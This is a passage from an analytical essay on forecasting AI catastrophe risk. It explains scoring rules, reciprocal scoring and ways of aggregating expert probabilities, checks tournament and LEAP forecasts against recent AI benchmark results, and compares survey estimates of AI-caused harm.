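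They also asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of a public statement that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. Earlier polls with the same wording found agreement from 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Wording can't explain the gap of more than 50 points between the audience and the undergraduates, who were at or near the same university. Two years of news about AI may account for some of it, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend the talk.

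The evening also changed people's answers. After a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation and some audience questions, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. This rise was three times as large as the one in AI Impacts' mean between its last two rounds. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, the mean rose by 12 points and nobody's answer fell. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them, though ten people are too few to establish a pattern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may have felt some pressure to agree.

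### Why a score barely notices a tenfold error

Forecasting researchers often try to get careful and honest answers by paying people for accuracy. The most common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − outcome)²,

where *p* is the forecast and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Some researchers, including Karger and colleagues, use a version that doubles every score.) If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

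*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. She therefore does best by stating what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would not be proper, because anyone who thought an event less than 50% likely would do best to answer zero.

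However, the penalty for an error depends only on its size in percentage points. If the truth is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. It would be the same if she said 50.9% when the truth was 50%. The first error matters much more, because it makes a catastrophe look ten times less likely than it is.

Luck easily hides a penalty that small. Suppose one person answers 1% and another 0.1% on 100 unrelated questions where the true probability is always 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, and then the second person gets the better score. It would take about 2,000 such questions for the first person's expected lead to be twice the standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than luck.

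Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic rule for extreme risks. Each forecast earns ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability it gave to what actually happened, and higher scores are better. Under this rule, saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% lowers the expected score by 0.014, nearly 90 times as much as saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. If a forecaster says that something is impossible and it happens, her total score becomes minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise it.

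This gives forecasters a much better reason to think about the difference between 1% and 0.1%, but it doesn't create more evidence. Telling the same two people apart would still take about 1,100 questions, because a rare event usually doesn't happen and so provides little information about who was right, whichever rule is used.

Some scholars would penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, since underestimates are more dangerous. Karger and colleagues oppose this. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be. If politicians ignore any risk below 1%, they argue, researchers should educate the politicians rather than change the forecasts. This is surely right for published surveys. A minister who suspected that forecasters had inflated their numbers would have to guess by how much, and she would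 trust the next survey less.

No scoring rule can work in the ordinary way for extinction, because forecasters can be scored only if humanity survives. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of *p* then gets a Brier score of *p*², so her best answer is zero whatever she believes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander considers whether such incentives lowered superforecasters' answers in 2022, and whether experts were thinking of their reputations. Prizes due in 2100 are a weak incentive anyway, and Karger doubts that the prospect of $10 by then would make anyone more careful.

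These limits are a weaker objection to forecasting tournaments than they may seem. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to Nassim Taleb, a prominent writer on rare events, point out that the research on superforecasters was meant to help intelligence analysts, not to measure the risk of extreme disasters, so it used questions that could be settled quickly. They say the approach tries to predict as many events as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to warn of disasters that threaten whole systems.

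### Paying people to predict one another

The tournament's organisers partly avoided the problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group will say. In the version Karger and colleagues propose, researchers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The researchers can then score a forecast about 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

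The method relies on the other team being thoughtful. If a forecaster expects that team to study the evidence and report what it finds, the best way to predict its answer is to study the same evidence. Karger contrasts this with predicting the answer of a random passer-by in New York, where a forecaster might say 50% no matter how much they know.

Rewarding forecasters for predicting another team's median can discourage them from reporting what they know. Suppose a virologist knows of an unpublished result that leads her to put some risk at 3%, and she expects the other team's median to be 0.4%. To win, she should answer 0.4%, which leaves her information out of the results. Two teams could also agree on a number in advance, or both settle on 1% because people tend to give numbers like that. Karger and colleagues say that the ground rules have to make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive.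 Rules can discourage both, but they can't give forecasters an incentive to report evidence that nobody else has.

Participants in the tournament gave their own beliefs about the long-run risks and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. The institute mostly reports participants' own beliefs, so the well-known estimates of 3% and 0.38% for AI-caused extinction come from answers that carried no direct reward for accuracy.

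One experiment has tested the idea on questions with known answers. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One gave forecasts without pay, another earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. Both paid groups were more accurate than the unpaid one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, reports that the people who predicted the superforecasters did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy, though the difference wasn't significant. They also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

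But these participants were predicting the answers of a separate group of proven forecasters, who were not trying to predict theirs in return. According to the review, this is closer to a simpler method in which researchers score each answer against a good outside estimate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether two teams trying to match each other would settle on a safe number. The same researchers also ran a study with two such teams, but its outcome couldn't be observed, so it showed only how the method would work in practice.

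People who are good at predicting others' forecasts may still be better forecasters in general. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that tournament participants who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to be more accurate on short-range questions. It is unclear how far into the future this holds.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of existential risk. This doesn't show that the risk is low. People often assume that others think as they do, so in any group where most people give low estimates, those people will tend to be the best predictors. Suppose seven people in a group of ten put a risk at 1%, three put it at 10%, and all of them expect the others to agree with them. The median is 1%, so the seven predict it perfectly and the three don't, whether the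 true risk is 1% or 10%.

### Three ways to average five answers

Once the answers are in, researchers have to combine them, and the formula they choose can matter as much as the experts they recruit. The mean of *n* answers is (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*, and the median is the middle one. A third method first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 0.25, or 1 to 4. The geometric mean of the odds is

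*G* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

and *G* / (1 + *G*) turns the result back into a probability.

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. The table shows each average and how it changes if one of the extreme answers becomes more extreme.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 14.6% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 60% becomes 90% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |
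| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 14.6% | 2% | 0.8% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert and hardly at all on the least worried one. The geometric mean of odds responds to both. If one person answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others answer. Some people give answers at or near zero, and one sceptic in the institute's 2023 debates ended with a forecast of 0.0001%.

The mean makes most sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. If each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is 14.6%. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are estimating the same thing and each is off by some factor, as likely to be too high as too low. The median requires the least trust in the exact numbers, since it uses little more than their order. It would stay at 2% even if the two experts with the highest estimates became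 certain of catastrophe.

New evidence also affects the averages differently. Suppose all five experts learn something that multiplies their odds by ten. If each expert updates separately, the mean of their new answers is 35%. Applying the same evidence to the old mean of 14.6% instead gives 63%. With the geometric mean of odds, both methods give 24%.

The mean is consistent, despite this apparent flaw, if whoever uses it also changes how much they trust each expert. If the evidence is what a worried expert would have expected to see, it should make us trust the worried experts more. Giving everyone equal weight again after the update ignores this, and adjusting the weights properly leads back to 63%.

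Testing the averaging formulas on real forecasts won't show which is best any time soon. If the true probability is 2%, answering 3.1% raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.00012, so it would take thousands of resolved questions about rare events to show that one formula beats another. A result from questions about elections or oil prices might not apply to catastrophes, where the answers are much more spread out. Surveys would do better to publish all individual answers so that readers can apply whichever average they think is right.

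### Weights and extremes

All three formulas give every expert the same weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The experts give ranges for quantities in their own field whose true values are known to the analysts but not to them. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time gets a good score for calibration, and narrower ranges get a better score for informativeness. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and experts who do badly enough may get no weight.

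In the example above, if the expert who said 60% failed the test and the others were weighted equally, the mean would fall from 14.6% to 3.3%. If the expert who said 0.1% failed instead, the mean would rise to 18.3%.

Cooke's method assumes that people who judge the test quantities well will also judge the real question well. This is plausible when the two are similar, as when engineers estimate known and unknown failure rates for the same kind of valve. For AI catastrophe, the test questions would have to be about things like next year's models. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was not correlated with beliefs about existential risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably have barely changed the averages.

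Karger and colleagues thought that choosing participants for such tournaments mainly for forecasting skill would probably give more accurate forecasts than choosing them mainly for a diversity of views. But they thought choosing mainly for diversity might be better for finding good warning signs and explanations.

Another adjustment, called extremizing, pushes an average away from 50%. One version raises the odds to a power greater than one. Suppose two doctors each think a patient has a 50% chance of some illness. They see the results of different tests, and each raises the estimate to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone who saw both results would say 94%, because each doctor has evidence that the other lacks. Squaring the odds of 80%, which are 4 to 1, gives 16 to 1, or about 94%.

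For rare catastrophes, this adjustment can give a badly wrong answer. Squaring the odds would turn the five experts' 3.1% into 0.1%, which would be right only if they had all started near 50% and found separate reasons to go lower. Suppose two experts start from a historical rate of 0.1%, and each independently finds evidence that raises the estimate to 1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate about 9%, while squaring the odds of the experts' average gives 0.01%. The adjustment should push the average away from where the experts started, which need not be 50%. If they have all read the same papers, they have little separate evidence to combine, so there is no reason to adjust the average.

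### Disagreement and doubt

When panellists give ranges instead of single probabilities, researchers can combine the whole ranges. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues turn each expert's three values into a full distribution of possible outcomes, then average these into what they call a pooled distribution. This shows what the average expert expects across all outcomes.

A pooled distribution can be wide because individual experts are unsure, because they disagree, or both. Suppose one expert expects people to use AI in 10% of work hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within their forecasts is 10², or 100. The variance between their central forecasts, which lie 10 points on either side of 20%, is also 100. Individual uncertainty and disagreement therefore each contribute half of the total variance of 200.

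LEAP's panel is close to this example, since 49% of the variation in its forecasts comes from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. If the experts all agreed on a central forecast but stayed as unsure as they are now, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%. Discussion among experts could therefore narrow the forecasts only to a limited extent, even if it worked much better than it did in the tournament.

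The usual summary of LEAP's forecasts, the median low and high values, describes how unsure a typical expert is about her own forecast but leaves out how much the experts disagree. The pooled range would normally be wider because it also includes the differences between experts, which can be very large. A quarter of LEAP's experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be below 10%.

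Pooling also requires an assumption about the extremes. Experts give only the values at 25%, 50% and 75%, so half of each expert's probability lies below her lowest answer or above her highest, and the researchers have to choose how to distribute it. Their choice has little effect on the middle of the forecast, but it could greatly change the estimated chance of an extreme outcome.

For its questions about global catastrophe, LEAP collects a single probability from each expert, so it can't separate experts' own doubt from disagreement between them in this way. One expert may answer 1% after years of studying the subject and another because it seemed suitably small, and both answers count the same.

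## How the forecasters' earlier predictions turned out

Many of the people who made forecasts about global catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 also predicted nearer events, such as when AI would win a mathematics medal. Some of those nearer predictions can now be checked, although it is too early to score the catastrophe forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

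| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. They weren't independent, since each depended on how quickly language models improved in general, so they look more like one large surprise than four separate ones.

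The medal was partly due to luck. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. With a less favourable set of problems, the first gold might have come a year later, still well before the experts' median date of 2030 and the superforecasters' 2035.

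Participants overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This probably helps explain why the groups were similarly accurate overall, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate.

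Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and both formulas do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. That is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one member's opinion. The results are less reassuring about forecasts of catastrophes, where there is no trend to extend and the no-change formula will be right until a catastrophe happens.

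### LEAP's forecasts and the results of 2026

LEAP is much younger than the tournament, and most of its questions are about 2030 or later. AI has already reached or approached several of the levels that its experts forecast:

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 75% by 2030 | 98% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
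| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | Roughly level in July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Murphy and colleagues, 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to score at least 90% on the first three tiers by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the company's newest model, gives a score only for Tier 4 in its headline claims. But a system that solves nearly all of the Tier 4 problems, which are the hardest, should solve three-quarters of the easier ones, so AI has very probably passed the panel's figure about four years early.

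The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel because LEAP's experts were forecasting scores on a faultier version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so even a perfect mathematician might have lost marks on the earlier version. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so there is reason to be wary of its own report. But the forecast was still wrong unless the 98% figure is badly off.

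The coding forecast proved wrong sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers LEAP's fourth wave, which closed on 20 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached the coding level that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" AI progress.

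That seems right about the direction, but the 33% score came from solving five of only 15 problems. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had already solved. With so few problems, luck matters. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would still get at least five out of 15 about one time in six. A lucky score also stands, because a worse result on a later set of problems can't lower the figure used to settle the question.

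In Wave 8, panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos preview raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that this already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours and nearly matched the superforecasters' 3.5 hours.

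The panel's longer-term forecasts fit badly with its short-term ones. The median expert expected the figure to more than double in about eight months, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, but not to reach 8 hours, slightly more than another doubling, until 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. People often answer inconsistently when one question fixes the date and another fixes the quantity, as these did, so the later dates look less reliable than the short-term forecasts. Some panellists may, however, have had reasons to expect a sudden slowdown.

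Predictions about AI's own forecasting ability are harder to judge. In the Wave 5 results quoted by Good Judgment, superforecasters expected AI to beat their 2024 baseline on the institute's ForecastBench test by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in July the institute found AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. He works with a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time.

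The question remains open because AI forecasting bots have roughly tied with professional forecasters but not beaten them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's ten professionals outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. It would be surprising if AI took until 2030 to close the remaining gap.

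Underestimates show up first when LEAP is checked this early, even if the panel's errors will eventually balance. AI could pass a level forecast for 2030 as early as 2026, which would show that the forecast was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be identified until 2030. LEAP's experts may still prove to have expected too much from self-driving cars, AI companionship or AI-discovered drugs. The tournament's benchmark results are better evidence of a general bias, because forecasters could have missed those in either direction.

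### Do they learn from it?

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI will outperform people at everything moved from 2061 to 2047. Forecasters should revise their predictions when they are repeatedly surprised in the same direction, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* questions whether this shift was a response to evidence. It may instead reflect an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away.

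The habit of always saying "about 20 years" can't explain the whole change. It would make the predicted date later with each survey, but the date moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. In 2016 the date was 45 years away, which is outside the habitual range. By 2023 it was only 24 years away, so the habit is a better reason to doubt the newer answers than to doubt the shift itself.

Of the 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who rated AI's importance in both the first and eighth waves, 74% changed their rating by no more than one point on the ten-point scale. Another 15% raised it by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Large increases were only slightly more common than large decreases, even though AI beat many near-term forecasts in the nine months between those waves. The forecasters weren't necessarily being stubborn, since someone can be wrong about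 a coding test and still reasonably think that such tests are weak evidence of how much AI will matter in 2040.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Not everyone underestimated AI. For a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how things would stand at the end of 2025. Most came through the site's newsletter and social media, and they were an unusual group. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with the survey's organisers, gives these results:

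| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

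Some of these starting figures went out of date while the survey was open. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, so a forecast of 40% is less impressive than it looks. The survey's respondents were also predicting about one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to predict two or three years ahead and had never used ChatGPT. Still, some of the respondents' benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low, mostly not by much.

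Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. This result doesn't support the idea that worried people understand AI better.

The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, which was the top of the range of growth rates many of them mentioned, gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They overestimated public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

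### From capability errors to risk errors

If experts underestimate what AI will be able to do, it seems to follow that they underestimate the danger too. The best argument for this is that LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Anyone who shares those views and learns that progress is faster than they expected should raise their overall estimate.

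How far she should raise her overall risk estimate depends on how much more likely she now thinks rapid progress is. Suppose she gave rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treated all other cases as slow progress. Her overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the results of 2026 raise her chance of rapid progress to 50%, the risk rises to 6%. Even if she were certain of rapid progress, it would be only 10%. On these figures, being wrong about speed could make her estimate several times too low, but the outcome would still be improbable after she corrected it.

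That ceiling is reliable only if the conditional forecasts are, and they come from the same people. Someone who misjudged how soon AI would do difficult mathematics may also have misjudged how such an AI would affect the world. This second error could be in either direction, and we can't tell which from a mathematics score.

Not every capability result bears on the dangerous scenarios, either. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, and how particular test results would change their estimates. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median would rise to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. If AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a day, the medians would barely move, since many forecasters already expected AI to master that test by 2027. AI passed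 the human level on RE-Bench in 2025, at least on the five of its seven tasks covered by the best available result. A forecaster in METR's study could consistently respond to this by barely changing their estimate. Epoch AI also points out that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code.

The biology forecasts show most clearly the risk of inferring harm from test results. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Someone who saw the first error might have raised the second forecast, which would have made it less accurate.

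People also respond to what AI can do, which is why some of the concerned participants in the 2023 debates lowered their risk estimates after GPT-4 appeared. Revenue figures show that companies and consumers are buying AI faster than even optimists predicted, which weakens another common reason for being less worried, that adoption will be slow. However, buying a chatbot subscription is very different from giving AI control of critical infrastructure such as a power station.

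The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. If people gave low risk estimates mainly because they underestimated AI, those who forecast AI accurately should have been more worried. The general accuracy score could hide such a link because it also counts forecasts on other topics, such as hydrogen, so a better test would rank people on the AI questions alone. As a group, the experts forecast AI more accurately and also gave higher risk estimates, which fits the idea that low estimates came from underestimating AI. But it fits equally well with experts expecting more change in everything they study, as their climate forecasts suggest.

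On balance, the recent results are a good reason to distrust LEAP's dates for new capabilities and a modest reason to raise its estimates of risk. But it would be a mistake to raise those estimates in proportion to how far the experts missed a benchmark.

### The few forecasts about harm

Very few forecasts about harm from AI can be checked yet. The closest examples are three questions in the AI Digest survey about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could be scored. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few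 to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

These forecasts concern companies' risk levels rather than harm itself. A company raises a risk level when it judges that a model could help someone do damage. Epoch AI says forecasters wrongly doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons, and counts GPT-5.2 as having reached that capability. The laboratory trial found no such help from mid-2025 models. Both could be true, since GPT-5.2 is newer and the trial was small, but the company's risk level doesn't replace evidence of what people can actually do with the model.

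The 2022 tournament included questions about nuclear and biological weapons, but many of the unlikely events it asked about didn't occur, so the results are little help in telling who judged those risks best. More of its questions can be checked in 2030, including whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon with significant casualties, and how many international health emergencies have killed at least 10,000 people (experts and superforecasters both expected about two). Another is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

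LEAP's first useful test on harm should come sooner, when the FBI publishes its figure for 2026 cybercrime losses. The median expert forecast $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A total of $50 billion would clearly miss both forecasts, but a total of $28 billion would be hard to score because nobody will know until 2030 which forecast applies.

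## Why the surveys' numbers differ

Too few forecasts of harm can be checked yet for track records to show which survey of AI risk is most accurate. But much of the difference between the surveys comes from what the researchers asked, and we can work out that part now.

Two estimates from outside the expert surveys are useful because they cover harms of intermediate size. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that AI kills more than a million people within ten years. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, covers events that cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The rows below are ordered from the mildest harm to the worst.

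| Survey and date | Respondents | Harm from AI | Period | Assumption | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | One event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To end of 2050 | None | Median | 62%; 70% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Site users | One malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | None | Median | 40% |
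| Delphi study, September–November 2025 | 120 specialists in dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, from that risk alone | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Business as usual; pragmatic mitigations | Mean | 21.5%; 12% |
| Samotsvety, October 2024 | Forecasters | Over 1 million deaths | Ten years | None | Group aggregate | 9.7% |
| LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | Experts | Death of over a tenth of humanity | To end of 2030 | Slow progress; rapid progress | Median | 0.08%; 1% |
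| 2022 tournament, June–October 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Death of over a tenth of humanity | To 2030 | None | Median | 0.35%; 0.01% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No deadline | None | Median; mean | 5%; 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | No deadline in the main version | None | Median; mean | 10%; 18.3% |

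LEAP best shows how much the definition of harm matters, because the same panel answered two of these questions in one survey. Its experts' medians imply about a 15.5% chance of a major harm event by 2031, roughly 15 to 190 times the 0.08% to 1% chance they imply for a global catastrophe by 2030.

Who answers can matter as much. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question about the death of a tenth of humanity. According to Hadshar, the experts' median was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about seven times for 2050 (5% against 0.73%) and under six times for 2100. Experts in different surveys gave much closer figures. The tournament experts' figure for 2030 lies between LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts, and their figures for 2050 and 2100 are at or just above LEAP's rapid ones, although the institute recruited the two groups of experts about three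 years apart.

### The closest comparison

LEAP's major harm event and the Delphi study's catastrophic harm are the best pair to compare because both have a threshold of $100 billion. The LEAP experts' answers imply a 15.5% chance of a major harm event by 2031. This is the product of two medians, a 62% chance of an event by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if it happens, it happens by 2031. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous capabilities alone, and at 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks.

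The 15.5% is only a guide, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts give the event chances of 40%, 62% and 95%, and give early arrival, if the event happens, chances of 25%, 40% and 20%. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in LEAP, and their product is 15.5%. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives 10%, 25% and 19%, so the median forecast for 2031 is 19%.

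The Delphi study's figure is 1.4 times LEAP's, although the thresholds suggest that LEAP's should be higher. LEAP's thresholds are lower (50 deaths instead of a million, for example), so any single event that reached the Delphi study's threshold for deaths or losses would also count in LEAP. LEAP's question also covers many smaller disasters, such as a software fault that derails one full train, and it covers every kind of AI risk instead of one of 24. The usual explanation for differing figures, that the surveys asked about harms of different sizes, therefore makes this gap harder to understand.

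The gap to explain is probably closer to threefold. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance to a malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, and an 80% chance to one causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If LEAP's lower death threshold also doubles the probability, the Delphi panel would have given about 40% to LEAP's question. This is a crude guess, because the Metaculus thresholds differ in dollars as well as deaths.

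The numbers differ partly because LEAP's question requires a single event, while Delphi panellists could add up harm over five years. The Delphi question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study's interactive charts. Two hundred cyberattacks that cost $500 million each would reach $100 billion, but none of them would count for LEAP unless it killed 50 people. Adding up harm raises the Delphi figure mainly through financial losses, because it would take 20,000 disasters with 50 deaths each to reach a million deaths.

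Counting intangible harms also raises MIT FutureTech's estimates relative to LEAP's. When a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts in MIT FutureTech's survey had to use the highest severity level. A total surveillance state that killed few people and cost little would therefore count as catastrophic in that survey but not in LEAP's. Suppose an expert gives an 8% chance to catastrophic deaths, 8% to catastrophic losses and 8% to a catastrophe for rights or democracy, and treats the three as independent. Her chance of at least one is 22%, but it would be 15% if the catastrophe for rights or democracy were left out. This may matter a lot for dangerous capabilities, because the definition that panellists saw included persuasion, manipulation and political strategy as well as weapons.

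The Delphi panel also had to assume that nobody adds new safeguards, whereas LEAP's experts could expect some. If a Delphi panellist gave the average answer for each scenario and thought business as usual and pragmatic mitigations equally likely, they would put the overall risk at about 17%.

Another difference is that the Delphi figure is a mean and LEAP's is a median. Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi panellists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. For AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a mean more than three times the median. On the Metaculus question in late 2024, when 36 people had answered, the mean was 30.5% and the median 25%, a ratio of 1.2. Dividing the Delphi mean of 21.5% by these two ratios gives medians of about 7% and 18%. These are guesses, but anyone could calculate the true median from the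 study's published data.

Even the smaller ratio, applied to the 17% above, gives 14%, which is already below LEAP's figure.

The effect of who answered is harder to quantify. Having specialists rate their own subjects probably raised the Delphi estimates, though it may also have made them better informed. Self-selection probably raised them too. LEAP's researchers reweighted their responses, but Saeri and colleagues only suggest doing so in future studies.

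Forecasting practice may explain less of the difference than it first seems to. Superforecasters gave much lower figures than experts for the death of a tenth of humanity, but a higher one for LEAP's major harm event. Losses of $100 billion over five years are much closer to that event than to the death of 800 million people, so a panel of superforecasters might not have lowered the Delphi estimates much. LEAP's experts had months of practice with questions that have strict resolution criteria, but nobody has tested whether this practice lowers their estimates of harm.

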